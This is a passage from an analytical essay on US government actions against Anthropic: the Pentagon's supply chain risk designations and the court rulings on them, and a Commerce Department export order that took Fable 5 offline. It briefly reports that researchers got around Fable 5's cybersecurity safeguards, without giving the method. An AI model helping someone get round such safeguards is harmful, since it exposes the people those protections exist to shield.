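Lin then weighed the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's reasons for acting without a hearing. The risk of a mistake was high because Michael misunderstood the technology. In his memo, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. Anthropic could have explained this in a letter, but it learned of the grounds for the designation only after suing.

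The government replied that Anthropic had 30 days to ask for reconsideration and could go to court. Lin reasoned that a hearing after the penalty is enough only in an emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can freeze it. She saw no emergency here, since the Pentagon controls when it installs a new model. The Pentagon also decided to keep using Claude for up to six months, so it is hard to believe that it had no time to ask Anthropic a question.

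The section 3252 designation was also "arbitrary and capricious", the standard under which courts strike down inadequately reasoned agency decisions. This is narrower than what republican philosophers such as Pettit mean by arbitrary power, which depends on who controls the officials and not only on how they reasoned about a particular decision.

The designation was poorly reasoned. Hegseth announced the conclusion on a Friday, Michael supplied the reasons the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he dropped this claim and wrote about the danger of updates instead. The statute requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to explain this to Congress, but the record contained only a bare statement that there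 were none. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself.

Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk in any case. Section 3252 concerns covert attacks by an adversary, not a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. The government did not defend Hegseth's instruction to private companies and conceded that no statute authorised it.

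Anthropic lost some of its claims:

- Lin rejected its argument that the President had violated the separation of powers, because it had not shown that he clearly lacked constitutional authority for his order.
- It lost every claim against agencies that had not carried out the orders, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board.
- Five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, defeated a claim that they had unlawfully ended their dealings with Anthropic, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

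She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. The case therefore tested whether officials could publicly penalize a supplier over a disagreement in a way that affected its business everywhere, rather than whether a government must do business with a company whose terms it dislikes.

### The government's case and the D.C. Circuit

The government's most persuasive argument is that it needs reliable tools. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will not refuse an order because its developer disapproves. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also said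 an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

These incidents give the Pentagon a good reason to choose another supplier. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) is a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over its lawful military uses. Democratic governments also have a better claim than company executives to decide how an army fights, for the same reason that Lazar thought public health authorities should have decided how contact tracing worked.

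In its D.C. Circuit brief, the government argued that Hegseth had acted well within the discretion the statute gave him (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ*). At the 19 May hearing, two of the three judges were sympathetic to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao describing Claude as "a fundamental black box". Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted.

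On 25 September the court upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the case depended mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word covers only hostile acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that a person can manipulate something without bad intentions. Under that ordinary meaning, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks.

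ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might prevent Claude from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and contractually permitted. It said this was consistent with Lin's reading of section 3252, because that statute requires an "adversary" and its wording more clearly implies hostility.

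Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deliberately subversive or deceptive acts, in keeping with the words around it. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even if the restriction is lawful and the contractor acts in good faith.

The majority's reading fits the dictionary definitions, and Congress did write "any person" instead of "adversary". But it covers a wide range of ordinary business. A company that can cut off a customer for not paying could deny the government access to a product, and a company that sends software updates could manipulate a product. According to the National Law Review, the government could now treat either company as a supply chain risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the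 CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, calls the result troubling for a similar reason.

A definition that ignores motive could in principle limit discretion, because officials and judges can see what a product does more easily than they can discover what its maker intends. But it does little to limit discretion if almost every supplier meets it, because the secretary must then use some other basis to choose whom to designate. The statute would let an official treat similar suppliers differently, which is the discriminatory power Pettit warns about.

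The majority deferred to Hegseth on whether milder measures would have worked. Anthropic said that the Pentagon could have ended its contracts without labelling the company a threat. The majority replied that ending them for the same stated reasons would have harmed the company's reputation just as much. It also accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Claude entirely instead of reviewing each use separately, which would have been slow and expensive. This is a reasonable argument for removing Claude from Pentagon systems, but it is less convincing when applied to other contractors, who might have used Claude in defence work without putting it into a weapon.

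The majority doubted that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation, since the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin had dismissed similar evidence because her injunction suspended the penalties before the growth occurred. The D.C. Circuit had better reason to consider it, because the FASCSA designation was never suspended. Even so, investors may have expected Anthropic to win, or thought growth in its other business would make up for the loss.

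The majority held that due process allowed Anthropic's hearing to take place after the designation because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly. FASCSA ordinarily gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, as Lawfare explains, but Hegseth had declared the matter urgent. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief that it did not receive his 3 March determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

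Five weeks before this ruling, the D.C. Circuit had been stricter with the Pentagon in a case about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". It held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai and let it respond, because the government had not shown a particular need for urgency. But the court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected the procedure.

### Why the courts disagreed about motive

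The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim at an earlier step than the one Lin had mostly focused on. It found no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation, so the government had nothing to rebut. The majority pointed out that officials had tolerated years of advocacy and had kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. The court had already identified the contract refusal as what prompted the designation in its April *Order* (2026) refusing to suspend it.

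Much of the evidence fits both explanations.

| Evidence | As a sign of retaliation | As a sign of a contract dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Officials did not punish years of advocacy | They objected only when the criticism concerned their own demand | They did not mind Anthropic's opinions |
| Hegseth's threat of 24 February | It followed weeks of press coverage | He demanded a contract term, and did not demand silence |
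| Talks continued until 4 March | Officials did not really fear sabotage | Officials wanted the term, and did not want revenge |
| Trump and Hegseth wrote that Anthropic tried to "strong-arm" the military | The company used publicity as pressure | The company used its terms of service as pressure |

Hegseth's threat is good evidence for the government. He made it two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he apparently would have left Anthropic alone if it had signed. This suggests the designation would not have happened without the refusal. But the legal question is whether the refusal would have been enough by itself. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so nobody knows what he would have done to a company that refused and said nothing.

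The answer probably depends on the penalty. Hegseth had already ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so a company that quietly refused it could well have lost its Pentagon work. It is much less likely that he would have publicly accused such a company of betrayal and told every military contractor to stop doing business with it, or that Trump would have barred it from the whole government. Lin's conclusion is more convincing on those measures, which only she reviewed.

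The FASCSA designation is a closer case because it went further than ending a contract but not as far as the February orders. The majority could reasonably have found that the Pentagon would have issued it even without Anthropic's advocacy, but its finding that the advocacy played no part is hard to accept. Hegseth signed the FASCSA and section 3252 determinations on the same day, and the memo supporting the section 3252 designation cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as part of the risk.

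The courts also disagreed about how far to trust the executive. *Deference Follow Expertise Not Pretext*, an essay published by Just Security, argues that judges should usually defer if the Pentagon decides that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, because that is a judgment about military operations. It makes a distinction for cases where the Pentagon uses a security label to punish advocacy. But a judge can't tell which kind of decision she is reviewing until she looks at the evidence of motive, so she may never find out if she defers from the beginning.

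Neither ruling has settled the dispute. The FASCSA designation still restricts the use of Claude in Pentagon work after the D.C. Circuit's decision, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader orders. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in the California case. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

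On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an argument about the statute that they could adopt.

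### What the retaliation test does not reach

When officials have already penalised a company, a court applying the retaliation test asks whether they would still have done so if the company had kept silent. With his tough-luck test, Pettit similarly asks whether they would have done so without hostility, but he also asks what protects a company before anyone has harmed it. The conditions on a decision rule are also broader than the retaliation test, because they cover other officials as well as companies the government favours.

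In court, the government fails if it shows only that it could have imposed the penalty for a lawful reason. Under Pettit's republican theory, a company can object as soon as officials have the power to penalise it more or less at will. If a statute lets the secretary designate nearly any software supplier, a lawyer may cite that breadth to defend a particular designation, but a republican in Pettit's sense would object to the breadth itself.

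Suppose the head of a software company reads the D.C. Circuit's ruling and realises that her company's terms of service could make it a supply chain risk. She cancels an interview in which she planned to criticise the military's use of AI. Nobody has threatened her, and she has lost no contracts. Courts sometimes hear a case before the government imposes a penalty if the threat is credible enough, but she has only a general reason to be afraid. On Pettit's view, she already depends on the secretary's goodwill.

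Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is easier for a court to examine, because he made it directly to Anthropic. But he never carried it out, and Lin treated it only as evidence about the designation. She did not need to decide whether he could lawfully have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions, so the next company to refuse a Pentagon contract term will have to negotiate without knowing the answer. Other officials can also pressure companies with legally untested threats like this one, whether or not the threats would survive in court.

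The requirement of notice and a hearing comes closer to what republicans want, because it applies before the penalty and does not depend on proving a bad motive. If Michael had sent Anthropic his memo in February, the company could have corrected his account of how Claude works, whether he was biased or merely mistaken. But a hearing does little good if the official conducting it can ignore the answers, and the D.C. Circuit allowed Hegseth to postpone the hearing by declaring an emergency.

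The retaliation test also works badly against officials who leave no record. Lin observed that the Pentagon's broad freedom to choose its contractors would let it enforce Hegseth's boycott quietly, by denying new contracts to companies that worked with Anthropic. A company denied a contract this way might never learn why. At the California hearing on 30 July, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he would not say (Parloff's live report, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026).

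## Legal authority and the export order that took Fable 5 offline

Outsiders can rarely prove an official's motive, but they can more easily prove that he broke a rule that existed before he acted. Rule by prior law requires officials to use their powers only under rules that are public, general and fixed in advance. The Commerce Department cited published law for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but a developer reading that law could hardly have predicted the order.

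### Why the rule has to come first

A highways department posts a 20-tonne limit on an old bridge. A haulage firm can then buy lighter lorries or choose another route. If a guard turns back one of its 15-tonne lorries, anyone with the weighbridge ticket can show he was wrong without knowing whether he dislikes the firm.

This works only if the limit is public, applies to every firm and is set before the lorry arrives. If the department kept the limit secret, a firm would learn of it only at the bridge. If the guard could set a separate limit for each firm, he could choose a low one for a firm he disliked and still follow the rules. And if he could change the limit while a lorry was crossing, even a careful driver might break it.

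Fixed rules may not cover every danger. A bridge may crack in a way that no sign mentions, and a guard who waits for a new sign could let people die. But the law can settle beforehand who may close a bridge in an emergency, for how long, and who reviews the decision. The guard still has to judge the danger, but he acts within limits the law has already set.

A vague law does not solve the problem. A statute might let an official close any bridge whenever she considers the risk unacceptable. It would be public, general and passed in advance, but a haulage firm would learn almost nothing from reading it, and a court would have little to judge her decision against. On Lovett's account of arbitrary power, such a rule does not effectively bind the official.

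The Atlantic Council wants published criteria for AI models to state, at a minimum, which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a developer gets, and how the developer can appeal. A developer could then test its own model against the criteria before launch. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", as S&P Global (2026) reported. A fixed list of criteria might miss some dangers, but a limited emergency power could cover many of them.

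### From the letter to the restoration

The best evidence of what the government ordered is the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Dario Amodei on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (NewsTimes, 2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report, quotes its main instruction, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to get a licence before exporting either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Reuters also saw a copy, and its report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald), says Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

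Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and did not explain the security concern in any detail. According to the company, officials had described the evidence only verbally. It also said that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

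Both sides agree that someone had found a way around some of the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, but they disagree about how serious this was. Press reports attribute the discovery to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. When a member of Congress asked Kessler about this, he would not confirm or deny it, but he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

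The claim that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply is harder to trace. The Atlantic Council describes it as reported, while a law firm's article on Mondaq states it as fact. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately, and Lutnick's main instruction contains no grace period. An official may have given the deadline orally. Either way, Anthropic had no time to build a system for checking nationality or to get a court hearing.

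In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his explanation that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place. He also reserved the right to change the licence terms, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A partner on that list had access only for as long as Lutnick allowed it, and Pettit objects to this kind of dependence even when the powerful party is generous.

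Lutnick lifted the controls by letter on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Reuters saw this letter too, and the broadcaster DW reports that he acted after Anthropic agreed to conditions. Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

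The Commerce Department often explains its export restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it negotiated these conditions privately. Another developer therefore cannot tell whether the same promises would protect it from a similar order. It is also unclear what would happen if Anthropic broke one of those promises. Lutnick withdrew the order, so he would probably have to issue a new one.

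### How export controls work

Export controls let the US government decide who abroad can receive goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Much of this system is a good example of prior law, because an exporter can find its product on a public list, check which countries it needs a licence to export to, and apply for one if necessary.

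BIS can also act against a particular danger without changing the list. It privately notifies a company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip exports to China.

Secrecy makes sense when officials learn that a foreign buyer is a front for an army, because an announcement would warn the buyer. There is less reason for it when the letter takes a product away from millions of people, who will all notice the same day. BIS could have published the order and the kind of danger that prompted it while keeping its evidence secret.

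Officials also review these letters less thoroughly than ordinary licence applications. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that the letter to Anthropic did not need their approval and that no interagency review took place. An order that makes a model unavailable to everyone can therefore get less scrutiny than a request to export one product to one customer.

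Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries. The second was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the first ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict every foreign person.

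The government could defend the worldwide scope by pointing out that a Chinese agent can easily pretend to be in Canada, which is a reasonable concern with any online service. But the same agent could pretend to be American or pay an American to ask the questions, so a rule based on nationality would not have stopped him either. Only a complete shutdown would have, and the government did not ask for one in its letter.

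### Whether a hosted model is exported

When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a request, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only the answer. To treat this as an export, the government has to show that the model is a controlled item and that using it remotely counts as receiving it.

The export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. An AI model could meet that definition if it supplied information needed for an item such as a controlled hacking tool. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick did not say which items he had in mind. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding it.

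The second step is harder for the government. The "deemed export" rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, applies only when a company releases technology or source code to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 statement that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Any foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights probably do receive controlled technology, so the order had a firmer basis for them than for customers.

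In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also taken the position that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer does not receive the underlying technology or code. These opinions were still on its website at the end of June 2026. A lawyer who checked the website on the morning of 12 June would have had good reason to tell Anthropic that it could serve foreign customers without a licence.

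Congress seems to have had the same understanding. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of restricted technology. The bill was still pending in June. It makes the government's reading harder to defend but does not settle the question, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has.

The government has two possible replies:

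- **Copying through answers.** A rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this, so it could not easily dismiss the danger. But the export rules do not treat giving someone the machine-readable form of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. It would be odd if the possibility of copying mattered more for a model that the user never receives.
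- **Answers as technology.** Rozenshtein suggests that an answer could itself be controlled if it contains information needed to make or use a restricted item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. The user clearly receives the answer, so this avoids the dispute about access. It supports controls on dangerous answers, though, and Lutnick's order covered the whole model, including its help with recipes and tax forms.

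The second reply is better, but it justifies a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He could have required Anthropic to block specific kinds of answer until it had fixed the safeguards. Justifying a broad ban would require showing that Anthropic could not reliably block those answers, a factual claim the two sides dispute.

Anthropic's legal position had weaknesses too. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. But that argument fits badly with the claim that its customers never receive the model, because it is hard to say that a company has distributed software it hasn't given to anyone.

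No court has ruled on any of this. BIS may be entitled to change its interpretation of the rules for online services, because technology has changed a great deal since 2014. Under rule by prior law, it should announce the new interpretation before it penalises or stops anyone who relied on the old one.

### The exemption from ordinary review

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to consult the public before making many rules. The Act also lets people ask a court to overturn a decision that is arbitrary and capricious, the standard Judge Lin applied to one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic.

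Under section 4821 of title 50 (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, 2024), however, functions under the export control law "shall not be subject to" the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. Apart from two exceptions for matters covered elsewhere, this removes the duty to consult and the usual right to judicial review. A company that receives an "is informed" letter therefore cannot use the most common legal argument against a badly reasoned decision.

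Congress had understandable reasons for this exemption. A judge may know little about foreign armies, and a dangerous shipment could leave the country during a long court case. The exemption is easier to accept for decisions about particular shipments than for an order that stops a service inside the United States.

Some legal challenges probably survive. American courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims unless it does so clearly, and they sometimes hear claims that an official acted completely outside his statutory powers. But both kinds of claim are hard to win, because an official can make a poor decision on weak evidence without violating the Constitution or exceeding his powers.

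The 2018 Act also requires interagency review and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, including whether he had followed this requirement (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's testimony suggests that the department did not fully meet the requirement, if it applied. He maintained that no interagency review was necessary for the kind of letter the department had issued.

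### A last resort or an arbitrary ban

In the government's account, officials tried persuasion first. David Sacks, who had left his job as White House AI adviser in March, said that a trusted partner had shown officials the bypass. The officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...". In another anonymous account, published by Axios, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

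If this is true, the order was less abrupt than it looked, and Anthropic had a chance to avoid it. There is also a strong argument for acting quickly. Attackers can exploit a hosted model's weaknesses as soon as they learn of them, and a careful ruling six months later doesn't help a hospital whose computers have stopped working. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the danger might be large enough that a government would intervene over another technology that posed it.

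But the public evidence for the failed requests comes from a former official and anonymous sources. Anthropic did not mention any such request in its 12 June statement, and it called the order a misunderstanding. Even if officials did beg for hours, that is little time to investigate a technical claim. Anthropic said it had spent weeks before the launch, and thousands of hours in total, testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private experts.

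Anthropic also disputed the danger, saying that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic has a financial interest in this conclusion, so the outside support matters. Kessler said that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which the public has not seen. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a different part of the Commerce Department.

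The fix gives some support to each side. Anthropic worked with the government to train a better filter for the behaviour in the report, and 9to5Google quotes researchers at the Center as calling the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This suggests the original problem was worth fixing, but it does not show that the problem justified a shutdown, since a company losing business every day will improve a filter whether or not it thinks the danger is serious.

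Critics object to the method even if the danger was real. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that the most dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order an arbitrary licensing system imposed after the product was already on sale. It argues that officials used the rule about foreigners to stop everyone from using Fable. Sacks's account makes this plausible, because asking Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model has nothing to do with nationality.

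The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department acted before agencies could have set up the voluntary testing that President Trump had ordered ten days earlier. It also notes suspicion that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic contributed to the order, which the administration's allies deny. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, but he did not issue it, so his satisfaction is weak evidence about Lutnick's reasons.

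The critics have the better argument about procedure. Officials could have acted the same evening and still given Anthropic a written account of the danger and a date for reviewing the order. It is less certain whether Fable 5 should have gone offline at all, because that depends on evidence the government has not shared.

### The customer that sued

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It was evidently willing to fight the government, since it was already suing the Pentagon, but both of its newest models were offline and negotiation was a faster way to restore them. It also needed the Commerce Department's cooperation for future releases.

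A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. It is an American company that makes software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It filed in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, naming Lutnick among the defendants. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it had built its product around Fable 5 and could not recover the time it lost to competitors.

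Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the 2018 Act. This argument was a sensible choice given the exemption, since a claim that an official went beyond the statute is more likely to survive than a claim that he reasoned badly. The news site SAN notes that Legion did not raise the First Amendment, so the case would not have tested whether a model counts as speech.

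The government might have replied that it had not cut off Legion's American staff, because Anthropic chose to suspend everyone. That argument would have been weak if officials knew the company could not separate its users, and it would not have applied to the Canadian developers, whom the order covered directly.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms this. In it, Shutzer says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The order hurt Legion, but it lasted only 18 days, and no court had time to decide whether it was lawful. Courts usually decide only live disputes, so an official can avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order before the case gets far.

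### How the order scores

Equal treatment is the hardest standard to assess. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. This does not necessarily mean the government favoured OpenAI, since officials say they also made a request to Anthropic before issuing the order. GPT-5.5 is a more useful comparison because it was already public and, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws. It stayed online, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models.

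Officials treated the companies consistently if they tested GPT-5.5 and found it less dangerous, but if they never tested it, they responded to a report about one company and ignored the same risk in another. The four House members asked Lutnick whether he had evaluated every model against the same standard, and a public answer would do more than any other document to show which happened.

In the table, "partly met" means officials did some of what the standard requires, and "unknown" means there is not enough public evidence to judge either way.

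| Standard | Score | Public evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Not met | The law refers to an "unacceptable risk", and no public rule explained when that would apply to a hosted model. | Whether officials used an internal threshold |
| Stated reasons | Partly met | Lutnick named the danger of foreign military intelligence use but gave Anthropic no details in writing. | What the government's tests found |
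| Equal treatment | Unknown | GPT-5.5 stayed online, and OpenAI received a request about GPT-5.6 instead of an order. | Whether officials tested comparable models in the same way |
| Fit between means and risk | Partly met | The shutdown stopped misuse of the bypass, but it also removed every harmless use, and the order's test of nationality did not match the danger. | How serious the bypass was, and whether Anthropic refused a narrower remedy |
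| Route of appeal | Mostly not met | Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate, but the law excludes ordinary judicial review, and the only known lawsuit ended without a ruling. | Which claims a court would have heard |

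## Voluntary agreements backed by threats

Legion could sue over the June export order because Lutnick had put it in a signed letter. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 after a phone call from an official, there would have been no order for a judge to cancel. Courts usually have much less to review when officials get what they want by asking.

### How a request becomes hard to refuse

Suppose a licensing officer asks a bar owner to close at ten on Saturday because he expects trouble after a football match. No law requires her to close. But the officer can send inspectors to any bar in the city, and last week they shut a bar whose owner had refused a similar request. The city has never published which faults lead to a shutdown. She closes at ten and loses her best night of the week. If she complains to a judge, the officer will reply that closing was her choice.

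The pressure on her builds in four steps:

1. The officer requests something he has no clear power to order.
2. She knows he can punish her in another way.
3. No published criterion tells her when he would do so, so she cannot make herself safe by following the rules.
4. Once she complies, she has no order, fine or finding to appeal.

A change to any of these steps would help her. With a published list of faults, she could repair her wiring and stay open. If the officer had no inspectors, she could refuse at little risk, as developers could when the UK's AI Security Institute asked for access in early 2026. If he had to issue a written order, she could ask a court to suspend it.

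In Pettit's theory a credible threat is already a kind of interference. But the officer may never mention the inspectors, or even be thinking of them. He has then only asked the bar owner to close, and she does so because of what he could do. Informal agreements are therefore the clearest practical case of power that affects people without being used. An observer who counted penalties would conclude that the city had left her alone.

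Officials may gain more by threatening to use a power than by using it. If they impose a penalty, the company can challenge it in court, and the court might rule that they never had the power. They avoid that risk if the company gives in to the threat.

Such agreements are hard to study because people also say yes for good reasons. The bar owner may herself expect trouble after the match. Researchers can't tell from her agreement alone whether she could have refused without worrying about the inspectors.

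### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), President Trump called off a May 2026 signing ceremony for an order on frontier models, reportedly because several prominent technology executives objected to the draft. The draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days before release. The version he signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days, a change Just Security describes as critical to winning the industry over.

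Under the order published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The decision depends on a classified benchmark of a model's hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together.

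The order sets no date for a model's public release, though people often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security points out that the order also sets no limit on how long the partners' early access may last and never defines a trusted partner. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives the hypothetical example of officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and rejecting its Democratic counterpart, which nothing in the order would forbid.

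It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, since publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to get a particular score. But officials could describe the threshold in general terms without revealing the test questions. They currently share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company learns how its model was assessed when officials decide to tell it.

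The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The Center for American Progress considers the export controls that followed ten days later a "stark contradiction" of this clause. They contradict its spirit but probably not its wording, which limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which developers had most reason to fear. A third clause says that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a company that shared its model and was penalised anyway could not sue under the order.

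The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the White House does not plan to publish it. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they do not release, and officials review them under agreed security terms. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". This anonymous remark describes the incentive well. Unlike a rule, staying in the government's favor has no fixed requirements that a company can meet and then stop worrying about.

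In October, Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Developers that have joined presumably know some of the answers, but a start-up deciding whether to build a competing model may not know them.

According to Axios, the framework states that it does not restrict open models after their release. This has some logic, since nobody can recall published weights and a voluntary American scheme would not bind Chinese laboratories. But it means the government asks for early access to hosted models and has no equivalent arrangement for equally dangerous open ones. Under a framework based only on risk, the government would give open models at least as much attention before their release.

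### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

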